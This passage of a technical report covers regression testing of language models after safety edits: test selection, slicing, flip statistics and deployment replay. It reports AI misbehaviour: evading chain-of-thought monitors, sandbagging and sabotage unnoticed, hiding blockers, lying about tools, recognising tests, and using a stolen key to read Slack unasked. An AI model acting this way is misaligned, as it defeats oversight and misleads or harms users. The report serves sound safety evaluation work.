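1. **The target behaviour and its rewordings.** Some of the rewordings should have played no part in making the edit.
2. **Near neighbours of the target,** starting with those that the edit probably affects most.
3. **A fixed safety core.** These tests cover the most serious harms, and the developer runs them after every edit, however small the predicted effect.
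4. **Tests made from past incidents.** These also run every time.
5. **A random sample of everything else,** with a new sample for each edit.

For a ROME edit, the developer can rank the neighbours by their share of the change. Fine-tuning needs another measure. One option is to give both models a stored prompt $x$ together with the old model's reply $y$, which has $n$ tokens, and calculate how much less probable the reply has become per token:

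$$d = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}$$

Ranking tests by how much the edit changes the probability of the old replies is quick because neither model has to generate text. But it can miss rare failures. If the edited model now gives a dangerous reply once in 100 attempts and otherwise behaves as before, the old reply becomes only 1% less probable. Whether to rerun the safety core should therefore not depend on this ranking.

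OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests that check whether the model resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks, which matters because old jailbreaks show only whether known weaknesses have returned. GPT-6 Astra was a new model, but the same practice suits weight edits, especially since large numbers of AlphaEdit edits have weakened refusals. A developer that also trains the model on the old jailbreaks should keep some variants out of the training data, because otherwise the model may pass by recognising the exact wording.

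The random sample can catch regressions nobody expected, and it shows how well the rest of the selection works. If an edit broke 1% of the remaining tests, a random sample of 299 of them would have a 95% chance of including at least one broken test.

To judge the selection, suppose that the chosen tests reveal $R$ regressions and that a random fraction $s$ of the remaining tests reveals $r$ more. The estimated share of all regressions that the chosen tests caught is

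$$\frac{R}{R + r/s}$$

If the chosen tests reveal 18 regressions and a 10% sample of the remaining tests reveals two, there are probably about 20 among the remaining tests. The chosen tests then caught only 18 of about 38, or 47%. An estimate based on two regressions is very rough, but a result like this is a good reason to run the whole suite. After enough edits, these samples could also be used to train a test selector like Facebook's.

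### Testing by slice

In 2024, Wanqin Ma, Chenyang Yang and Christian Kästner argued from a case study of toxicity detection that developers should look for regressions in slices of the test suite, because the overall average can hide a decline in one area. A slice is most useful if the model performs consistently on it, either well or badly.

A developer can form slices by hand, for instance by subject and risk. *CASPER*, published in August 2026, presents a way to form them automatically and a way to decide which to test first. Its experiments used an AI agent that repairs software, with the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified as the test suite.

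CASPER calculates ten signals from the log of the agent's work on each task, including the share of steps the agent spent testing its changes and how many of the files in the correct fix it also edited. An evolutionary algorithm then divides the tasks into slices, combining and altering the best divisions over thousands of generations. It favours divisions where tasks in the same slice have similar signals and the same result under the old version, and where different slices are far apart.

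The resulting slices had 5 to 19 tasks each. On average, 97% to 98% of the tasks in a slice had the same result, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods. This advantage is unsurprising because CASPER used the results to form its slices and the clustering methods did not.

### How CASPER ranks slices after a change

After a change, CASPER runs one to four tasks from each slice on the new version. A classifier trained on other changes then labels each slice as regressed, improved or unchanged, based on the shift in its failure rate and the share of the slice tested. CASPER ranks slices labelled as regressed first. Within each label, it ranks slices by how much the agent's way of working changed, starting with the largest change, as measured by a model that predicts success from the signals.

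The experiments covered two changes of model and two changes of prompt. The score in the table measures how quickly a tester working down the ranking finds the slices that regressed. The highest possible score is about 0.75, because half the slices in each comparison had regressed.

| Change | Tasks solved, before and after | Slices that got worse | Random order | CASPER, one task per slice | CASPER, four tasks per slice |
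|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4%, 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4%, 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| First prompt change | 56.4%, 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8%, 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Three of the changes improved the agent's overall result but made some slices worse, which supports Ma and colleagues' case against relying on the average. The first prompt change mainly altered the instructions for submitting finished work, yet the agent solved 5.8 percentage points fewer tasks. A developer who fixes a safety flaw with a written instruction should therefore rerun the regression suite too.

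### Limits of the CASPER results

CASPER beat random order on every change, but the comparison favored it because CASPER had already run some tasks from every slice on the new version, while the random order used no results from that version. At four tasks per slice, CASPER had run 208 of the 500 tasks for three of the changes and 240 for the other. A fairer comparison would give a simple method the same results and let it rank slices by the number of new failures. With one task per slice, about a tenth of the suite, CASPER's advantage over random order fell to between 8% and 34%.

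The published scores also come from the best of 12 variants for each change. On the Claude change, with three tasks per slice, the best variant scored 0.52 and the worst scored 0.37, which is below the score for random order. A developer using CASPER on a new change would not know in advance which variant would score best.

Some of the regressions may not have been real. The experiments counted a slice as worse if its failure rate rose at all, so one extra failure was enough. Many slices contained only tasks that the old version had solved, so their results could not improve. If each task in a slice of ten had a 2% chance of failing at random on a rerun, the slice would appear to get worse 18% of the time. A significance test would help separate these chance failures from real declines.

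None of the four changes was a weight edit. CASPER also requires detailed logs of an agent's steps, and one of its signals requires a known correct fix. A chat model that answers a parent's question in one reply produces no such log, so the developer would have to devise new signals. For most safety edits, slices formed by hand are a better starting point.

### Official rules on retesting

Official rules tend to require a new assessment after an important change without listing which tests to rerun. The safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers models that could pose systemic risks. Companies that sign agree to update their safety report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. One example in the code is further training that materially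 changes the model's capabilities or tendencies. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it has to complete the new assessment before release.

A small safety edit may fall below this threshold, but the developer needs test results to show that the change is not material. In the earlier experiments, the size of an edit was a poor predictor of its effects.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more detailed expectations for medical devices that use AI. Its 2024 guidance describes change control plans, which a manufacturer can submit for approval before making any changes. The plan specifies the intended changes, the tests for each, and the acceptable results. It also assesses the risks, including how several changes might affect one another. The manufacturer can then make the approved changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

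A general chat model is not usually a medical device, so the FDA's approach would probably not apply to the drug-dose edit. The approach is still worth copying, because a developer who writes down the tests and the acceptable results in advance will find it harder to excuse a bad result later.

### A test list for the drug-dose edit

The list below follows the same order, with separate rows for cases that need different replies.

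| Tests | Examples | Wanted reply |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a feverish two-year-old | No dose, a short reason and a referral |
| Rewordings | Another drug or language, misspellings, or an age given ten messages earlier | The same |
| Medical neighbours | Adult doses, converting milligrams to millilitres, or how to store a syrup | As helpful and accurate as before |
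| Neighbours in wording | Mixing infant formula, a two-year-old's shoe size, or the weight limit of a car seat | As helpful and accurate as before |
| Professional use | A nurse on a children's ward asks for a check of a calculation | Whatever the developer decided before testing |
| Emergencies | A toddler has swallowed tablets, or a feverish baby is hard to wake | Immediate advice to get urgent help |
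| Safety core | Suicide, child abuse, weapons and other serious risks | Refusals and support at least as good as before |
| Past incidents | The conversation that exposed the flaw, and old jailbreaks adapted to ask for a child's dose | No dose |
| General conduct | Worried parents asking about school or sleep, and questions unrelated to children | Honest, ordinary help |
| Random sample | 300 other prompts from the suite | No worse than before |

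The developer can follow *PatchBench* in choosing the neighbours, using some harmless prompts that share the target's sentence structure and others that share its alarming words. A question about infant formula is particularly useful because it involves a baby, a weight and an amount in millilitres, but no medicine. If the edited model refuses to answer it, the edit has probably made the model react to those features.

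The emergency prompts need to be run repeatedly. If the edited model fails to give urgent advice 5% of the time, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem. Twenty runs have a 64% chance of revealing it, and 60 runs have a 95% chance. A pharmacist or doctor should read every emergency reply that the grading model marks as doubtful and a random sample of those it passes. The grading model may pass replies whose advice sounds helpful but comes too late in the reply.

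## Deciding whether the test results show a regression

A language model can fail a test it used to pass without having become worse, and its average score can stay level while it becomes much worse at one kind of question. A developer should therefore give the old and edited models the same prompts, count how many answers got worse and how many got better, and check whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. Whether the result counts as a regression also depends on how large a loss the developer is willing to accept.

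### Why one failed test proves little

Tests of language models can be flaky because the models sample their words. Suppose a model passes a test 90% of the time. If the developer runs the test once before an edit and once after, there is a 9% chance of a pass followed by a failure, even if the edit changed nothing. If a suite of 2,000 tests has 200 like this, about 18 would seem to get worse and about 18 would seem to get better.

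It may also be unclear how to classify a reply. After the drug-dose edit, the model might decline to give a dose for a two-year-old but mention that the table in the leaflet starts at 5 ml for that age. Pharmacists could disagree about whether this counts as a referral or a dose. The developer needs a written rule for such replies, and the people applying it should not know which model wrote each reply.

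Grading models make mistakes too. Suppose that both versions answer the same 1,900 prompts well, and that the grader wrongly fails 1% of good replies at random. The comparison will show about 19 prompts as newly wrong and about 19 as newly right, and these errors tend to cancel out. A grader that treats any mention of a pharmacist as a refusal is worse, because the edited model mentions pharmacists more often and the errors therefore make it look worse than it is.

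Sometimes the fault is in the test. OpenAI (2026) revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, 19 days after the model's release, because the original evaluation was misconfigured. After such a correction, the developer has to rerun the old model on the corrected test as well, or the comparison will mix two tests.

Running the suite twice on the unedited model is an easy way to measure most of this noise, because any differences between those two runs can't be due to the edit.

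### Negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the negative flip rate, the share of test items that go from right to wrong, to measure regressions in image classifiers. For $N$ test items with right answers $y_i$, old answers $\hat y_i^{\text{old}}$ and new answers $\hat y_i^{\text{new}}$, it is

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{\text{old}} = y_i,\ \hat y_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i\}$$

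The negative flip rate is the share of all test items that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The earlier experiments on popular facts divided by the number of items the old model got right, which gives higher figures. A positive flip is a change from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so accuracy stays the same whenever there are as many corrections as regressions, however many regressions there are.

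Yan and colleagues found many flips even when accuracy did not change. Two copies of an image classifier, trained from different random starting points, both scored 78.3%, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences went from right to wrong, replacing one copy with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2%. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a much more accurate one still gave a rate of 3%.

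Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, added the negative flip impact, which is the share of the new model's errors that the old model would not have made:

$$\text{NFI} = \frac{\text{NFR}}{\text{ER}_{\text{new}}}$$

where $\text{ER}_{\text{new}}$ is the new model's error rate. In one test, a model had to convert requests to a virtual assistant into a structured form. Moving to a larger model raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.0%. This modest gain combined about 4.6% of requests that became right with 3.3% that became wrong, so a quarter of the larger model's errors were new.

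Both studies compared separately trained models. A weight edit starts from the old weights and should leave most answers unchanged, so a flip rate as high as in those studies would be a bad sign.

### Ways to reduce flips

Copying the old model eliminates negative flips but fixes nothing. Yan and colleagues wanted the new model to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right. Their method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

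$$\lambda \sum_{i}\left[\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\}\right] D_i$$

$D_i$ is the distance between the two models' outputs on example $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every example gets the weight $\alpha$, and those the old model got right get an extra $\beta$. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the penalty cut the negative flip rate after retraining from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose by only 0.2 points. Simply giving more weight to examples the old model got right was much less reliable. It lowered the negative flip rate slightly on ImageNet but raised it from 7.8% to 11.1% on a second dataset.

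Averaging the outputs of many models worked best, with a rate of 1.7%, but the developer would have to replace both the old and new models with groups like this, which had about 16 times as many weights.

Cai and colleagues instead had the new model propose several answers and the old model choose among them. This beat distillation and averaging in every update they tested, and it could also raise accuracy. For a safety edit, it would be dangerous on the target prompts, since the old drug-dose model would probably choose the most confidently stated dose. Focal distillation is a better fit because, with $\alpha$ set to zero, it doesn't pull the edited model back towards answers the developer has marked as wrong.

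### Teaching a model to abstain

The obvious risk of the drug-dose edit is over-refusal. To limit this risk, Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, has the developer first decide what share of the old correct answers the new version may lose, then look for the method that abstains correctly most often within that limit.

Zhang's experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. Some questions had no valid answer, so the correct choice was "none of the above". Zhang's method, ReFrain, does not change the model's weights. A simple classifier uses the model's scores for the first word of its answer to estimate whether the question is answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, ReFrain replaces the answer with "none of the above". Zhang used a separate set of questions to set the threshold as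 high as the budget allowed.

The table compares ReFrain with three alternatives, including CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, which trains the model with extra information about whether the image and text match. The last two columns cover 5,626 answerable questions.

| Method | Correct abstentions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention training | 54.6% | | |
| ReFrain, budget of zero | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
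| ReFrain, budget of 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Fine-tuning on abstentions | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
| ReFrain's classifier at its default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |

EmbLoRA lowered accuracy by only 0.37 points, even though it made 62 previously correct answers wrong. Many of these were answers that earlier training had corrected. EmbLoRA preserved only 40 of the 57 corrections from that training, while ReFrain preserved 55 at the 0.5% budget.

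ReFrain's advantage was less clear on a fresh set of 912 answerable questions. ReFrain lost no right answers, but fine-tuning lost only four and corrected five wrong ones. Fine-tuning also abstained correctly slightly more often than ReFrain at the 0.5% budget. Even a budget of zero doesn't guarantee that ReFrain will keep every right answer on new questions. On two other versions of the model, it lost two and four right answers despite having lost none on the questions used to set the threshold.

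A developer could apply the same idea to a low-rank update by multiplying $BA$ by a number between 0 and 1 and choosing the largest value that stays within the budget. This is less predictable than raising ReFrain's threshold, which can only add abstentions, because a stronger weight edit can change any answer in either direction.

### A sign test for the drug-dose edit

Suppose the developer runs both versions of the drug-dose model on 2,000 prompts outside the target, with these invented results:

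| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 1,870 | 30 |
| **Old model wrong** | 18 | 82 |

Accuracy falls from 95.0% to 94.4%, a net loss of 0.6 points. The negative flip rate is 1.5%, and the negative flip impact is 30/112, or 27%.

A sign test shows whether chance could easily explain the loss. It ignores the 1,952 prompts whose result stayed the same. If the edit did no net harm, each of the 48 flips was as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18, in either direction, is

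$$p = 2\sum_{k=30}^{48}\binom{48}{k}\frac{1}{2^{48}} \approx 0.11$$

An imbalance this large would occur by chance about one time in nine, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level, but that doesn't show that the edit is harmless.

Using the same prompts for both models makes the comparison much more precise. The standard error of the net loss, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is about 0.35 points here. It would be about 0.71 points if each model had answered a different set of 2,000 prompts.

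### A regression in one slice

The developer had divided the suite into 20 slices of 100 prompts before running it. In the slice on adult doses, 14 prompts flip to wrong and one flips to right. The sign test now gives

$$p = 2\times\frac{15 + 1}{2^{15}} \approx 0.001$$

If the edit had no effect and each of the 20 slices had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of slices and so requires a p-value below 0.0025. The adult-dose slice's p-value is still below that threshold. In the other 1,900 prompts, 16 answers changed from right to wrong and 17 from wrong to right, so practically all the net damage is in the adult-dose slice, which lost 13 points of accuracy.

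The test assumes that the flips are independent. If the 14 failures were rewordings of two questions, they would be closer to two pieces of evidence than to 14. Several of Zhang's questions were also related because they shared an image, so Zhang calculated the margins of error by resampling whole groups of related questions.

Before the developer acts on the result, a pharmacist should read both replies for all 48 flips, which will take a little over three hours at two minutes a reply. Reading only the negative flips would be quicker, but it would bias the comparison toward the new model by correcting the grading mistakes that favor the old model and leaving those that favor the new one. The developer should also write 100 new questions about adult doses. That slice had the worst result of the 20, probably because of some bad luck as well as real damage, so a fresh set will give a better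 estimate of the loss.

A sign test is of little use for rare, serious failures. A slice needs at least ten flips to reach 0.0025, even if all are in the wrong direction. Three new failures among 100 emergency prompts would give a p-value of 0.25, but dismissing them would be reckless. The developer should rerun those three prompts many times on both models, since a high failure rate on even one of them would be a real regression.

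### When no failures appear

Suppose the edited model handles 3,000 emergency trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean result in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

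By the rule of three, if a test finds no dangerous replies in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate is about 0.1%. If users send 100,000 messages like those tested each year, that result is still compatible with about 100 dangerous replies a year.

Running 60 prompts 50 times each also produces 3,000 trials, but they provide little evidence about situations outside those 60. A grader that misses failures also raises the upper limit on the failure rate, from 0.1% to 0.125% if it catches 80% of them.

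### Showing that an edit is not much worse

A developer who treats "no significant difference" as a pass has an incentive to run few tests, because a small test rarely finds a significant difference. A non-inferiority test removes this incentive. The developer chooses a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and approves the edit only if the results rule out a larger loss.

With $b$ negative flips and $c$ positive flips among $N$ prompts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the net loss is approximately

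$$\frac{b-c}{N} + 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N}$$

For the drug-dose suite this is 0.6 + 0.7, or about 1.3 points. The edit would fail with a margin of one point and pass with a margin of two, so the developer must choose the margin before seeing the results.

If the edit caused no net loss and flips stayed as common as they are here, about 1,900 prompts would give it an 80% chance of passing with a one-point margin. If the true loss were 0.6 points, the same chance would require about 12,000 prompts. Each slice needs its own margin, because the overall average can stay within the limit even when one slice gets worse, as adult doses did. With 100 prompts and two or three flips, the result for a slice is uncertain by about three points either way, so the most important slices should be much larger.

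### Regressions in resistance to attack

The same counts apply to jailbreaks, where a negative flip is an attack that failed on the old model but succeeds on the new one. Small changes matter more for jailbreaks because attackers can try repeatedly. If an attack's chance of success rises from 1% to 2% per attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts rises from 39% to 64%.

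OpenAI found regressions in jailbreak resistance while preparing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which it released in November 2026. In response, it adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this only partly solved the problem.

Filters can hide such a regression. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the outside biosecurity group's tests, which included requests for help with evading screening. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused these requests, unlike earlier models tested the same way. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. A developer who uses a filter as a backup for the drug-dose edit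 should likewise test the model with the filter on and off.

### What should block a release

A blocking measure stops a release if the result crosses a set limit. A tracked measure only prompts further investigation. Blocking suits serious harms that the developer can measure reliably, while tracking suits measures that are noisy or not yet well understood. If every measure could block a release, there would be so many false alarms that people would start making exceptions.

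For the drug-dose edit, the limits and invented results might look like this:

| Measure | Limit set in advance | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency advice, 3,000 trials | No dangerous replies | None | Pass |
| Each slice of 100 prompts | No significant loss after correction | Adult doses: 14 to wrong, 1 to right | Block |
| All 2,000 prompts | Loss of more than one point ruled out | Up to 1.3 points | Block until more prompts settle it |
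| Length of replies | None | 12% longer | Track |

Real decisions are harder because one measure can improve while another gets worse. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised tasks, but OpenAI found it harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Astra was better at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

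OpenAI released the model and continued to investigate. It pointed out that the worrying results came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. This argument is reasonable, but the two results are not independent. Where testers detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, a loss of monitorability makes a good alignment score less convincing, so averaging the two measures would be a mistake.

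Later in September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to safety concerns. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for keeping to its authorised tasks and for telling users what work it had done (quoted from The Washington Post in IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain also said that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations of these behaviours.

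OpenAI released GPT-6.2 despite a related weakness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. OpenAI also substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

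The two decisions came seven weeks apart. They may be consistent, because GPT-6.1 also had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, and its failures may have been more frequent or harder to reduce. To judge whether a model should be released, outsiders would need to know the size of a change as well as its direction, and the limit the company had set beforehand.

### Models that recognise a test

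All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with users. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz argues that because tests are becoming more misleading, similar scores on alignment tests mean that developers are losing ground.

That depends on whether recognising a test changes what the model does. In the worst case, a model that recognises a share $a$ of its tests behaves perfectly in those and fails at its true rate $r$ in the rest. The measured failure rate is then

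$$r_{\text{measured}} = (1-a)\,r$$

Suppose the old and new models both fail 2% of the time with real users, but the old one recognises half of its tests and the new one recognises 90%. If neither fails a test it recognises, their measured failure rates are 1% and 0.2%, which looks like a fivefold improvement. Recognised tests also weaken the rule of three. If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 trials, only about 300 are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%.

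Developers can track how often each version mentions being in a test and compare its failure rates with and without such remarks. This check is partial because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Test prompts should also read like real messages from, for example, a worried parent, with typing errors, missing details and irrelevant remarks.

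## Replaying past conversations with the edited model

Replay means running a candidate model on recorded past conversations before any user sees its replies. The recordings include real user requests that no stored test covers. In OpenAI's trials, replay usually predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, but its forecasts of exact rates were no better overall than assuming no change. A developer testing a small weight edit can remove some of the error by replaying the same conversations with both the old and edited models.

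### Copied traffic in software

Software engineers can test a new version by sending it copies of real requests and discarding its answers, while the current version answers the users. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls this teeing. Engineers can also record requests and replay them later.

Two answers can differ for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp or a random number. X's *Diffy* (2015) describes a tool that sends each request to one copy of the new version and two copies of the old one. If the old copies' answers differ from each other about as often as they differ from the new version's, the tool ignores the difference.

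Gulzar, Zhu and Han surveyed 117 Google engineers about this kind of comparison in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*. One engineer said it had found hundreds of bugs that other tests had missed. Another had compared a program with itself, and the results still indicated a "significant regression".

Copied traffic is less reliable when one answer affects what happens next. For example, if both versions share a cache (a store of recent results), one can fill it and make the other look faster than it is. Changed code may also request data that the recording doesn't contain. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta handles such cases, for instance by redirecting changes meant for a live database to a test database.

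In a recorded conversation, the user's second message responds to the old model's first reply. If the edited model replies differently, the rest of the recording may no longer make sense.

### Deployment simulation step by step

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, largely avoids this problem by generating only one new reply per conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

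1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. Use an automated auditor to search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions, and calculate how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
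5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

The test of the method used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It covered 20 categories of unwanted behavior, including producing hateful content, fabricating facts and lying about tools. The sample included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and it excluded conversations with attached files.

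The only new kind of misbehaviour known from this period was "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The auditor would have found this before release, which is encouraging, but one fairly common behaviour is little evidence of how often the auditor would miss rarer ones.

Replay also gave models few clues that they were being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those in conventional evaluations.

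### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues could compare replay with OpenAI's usual evaluations for nine categories of disallowed content. The usual evaluations use difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Across the three model changes, 13 of the rates of disallowed content rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

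Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the comparison was a tie because no model failed any of the prompts. Without those cases, replay scores nine out of ten and the difficult prompts score seven out of ten, a smaller gap than in the headline result.

Forecasting exact rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. The table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

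| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, anticipating a threefold rise. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was expected to almost disappear but instead tripled, making it 21 times as common as predicted.

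Williams and colleagues also compared replay with the plain guess that every rate would stay the same. They scored a forecast $p$ against $K$ cases in $N$ real replies by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

where a lower score is better. Replay beat the plain guess in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results did not support the hypothesis that replay is more accurate (p = 0.66). This measure gives more weight to common misbehaviour. Replay's large advantage on lying about tools was almost exactly cancelled by its poor forecast for fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

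Replay did better in the categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, beating a guess of no change in eight of 11. But selecting categories that changed a lot puts that guess at a disadvantage, and a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much. Among the categories that changed less, replay beat that guess in only three of nine. This second result is more relevant to weight edits, because a small edit should leave most rates nearly unchanged.

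The GPT-5.4 forecasts deserve more trust than the earlier ones, which Williams and colleagues made retrospectively. They registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance and revised them after the model's release, but before looking at the real rates. They later corrected two mistakes that had favoured replay. After the corrections, replay predicted exact rates better than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories, down from eight.

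### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because users start having different conversations. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Any difference between the replayed and real rates had to come from the replay conditions, because the model and the mix of conversations were the same.

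The replay conditions caused most of the largest errors. If those conditions had matched the real product perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating replies through a different software pipeline from the one that served users, a problem they have since fixed. Developers should replay an edited model with the same system prompt, settings and tools that users will get.

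Using recent conversations may also help, because rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from changes to the system prompt, so it doesn't show how much users' behaviour changed.

### Agents and simulated tools

An AI agent's actions depend on files, websites and other systems that may have changed since the conversation was recorded. An untested model with access to the live systems could also delete data or leak a password during the test.

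Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate each tool's responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of the coding agent Codex. The simulator could consult the original recording, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. Without any of these resources, a judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, the judge made this mistake 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. The judge was another language model, so a better judge might still notice differences.

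OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol by having both models continue the same 54,218 internal coding tasks (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. Serious misbehaviour meant actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. If the models were equally prone to such actions, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about twice in 10,000 comparisons.

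Although some kinds of misbehaviour became less common, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. In one case, when a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

There are also reasons to doubt that serious misbehaviour halved. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and Astra's tends to reveal less than Sol's. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness made little difference: Astra had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, instead of 53% fewer. However, the models may sometimes have been aware of being tested without mentioning it.

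### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's private conversations, but they may be able to use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats, instead. Its creators gathered the chats in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to older ChatGPT models if they agreed to have their conversations published.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, better than a coin toss but not good enough to decide a release. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, since outsiders usually can't see it, raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be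 due to chance.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that WildChat also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the recordings were much older than the fault. WildChat did far worse on six agent-related categories, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done, where Sheahan and Carroll put the errors at about 37 times the size of the others. A few extreme misses probably inflate that figure, since the average error across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was only 3.6-fold.

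WildChat is poorly suited to testing long or specialised conversations. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. A company without its own recordings could use WildChat to look for general damage from an edit, but would probably find few conversations close to the edit's target.

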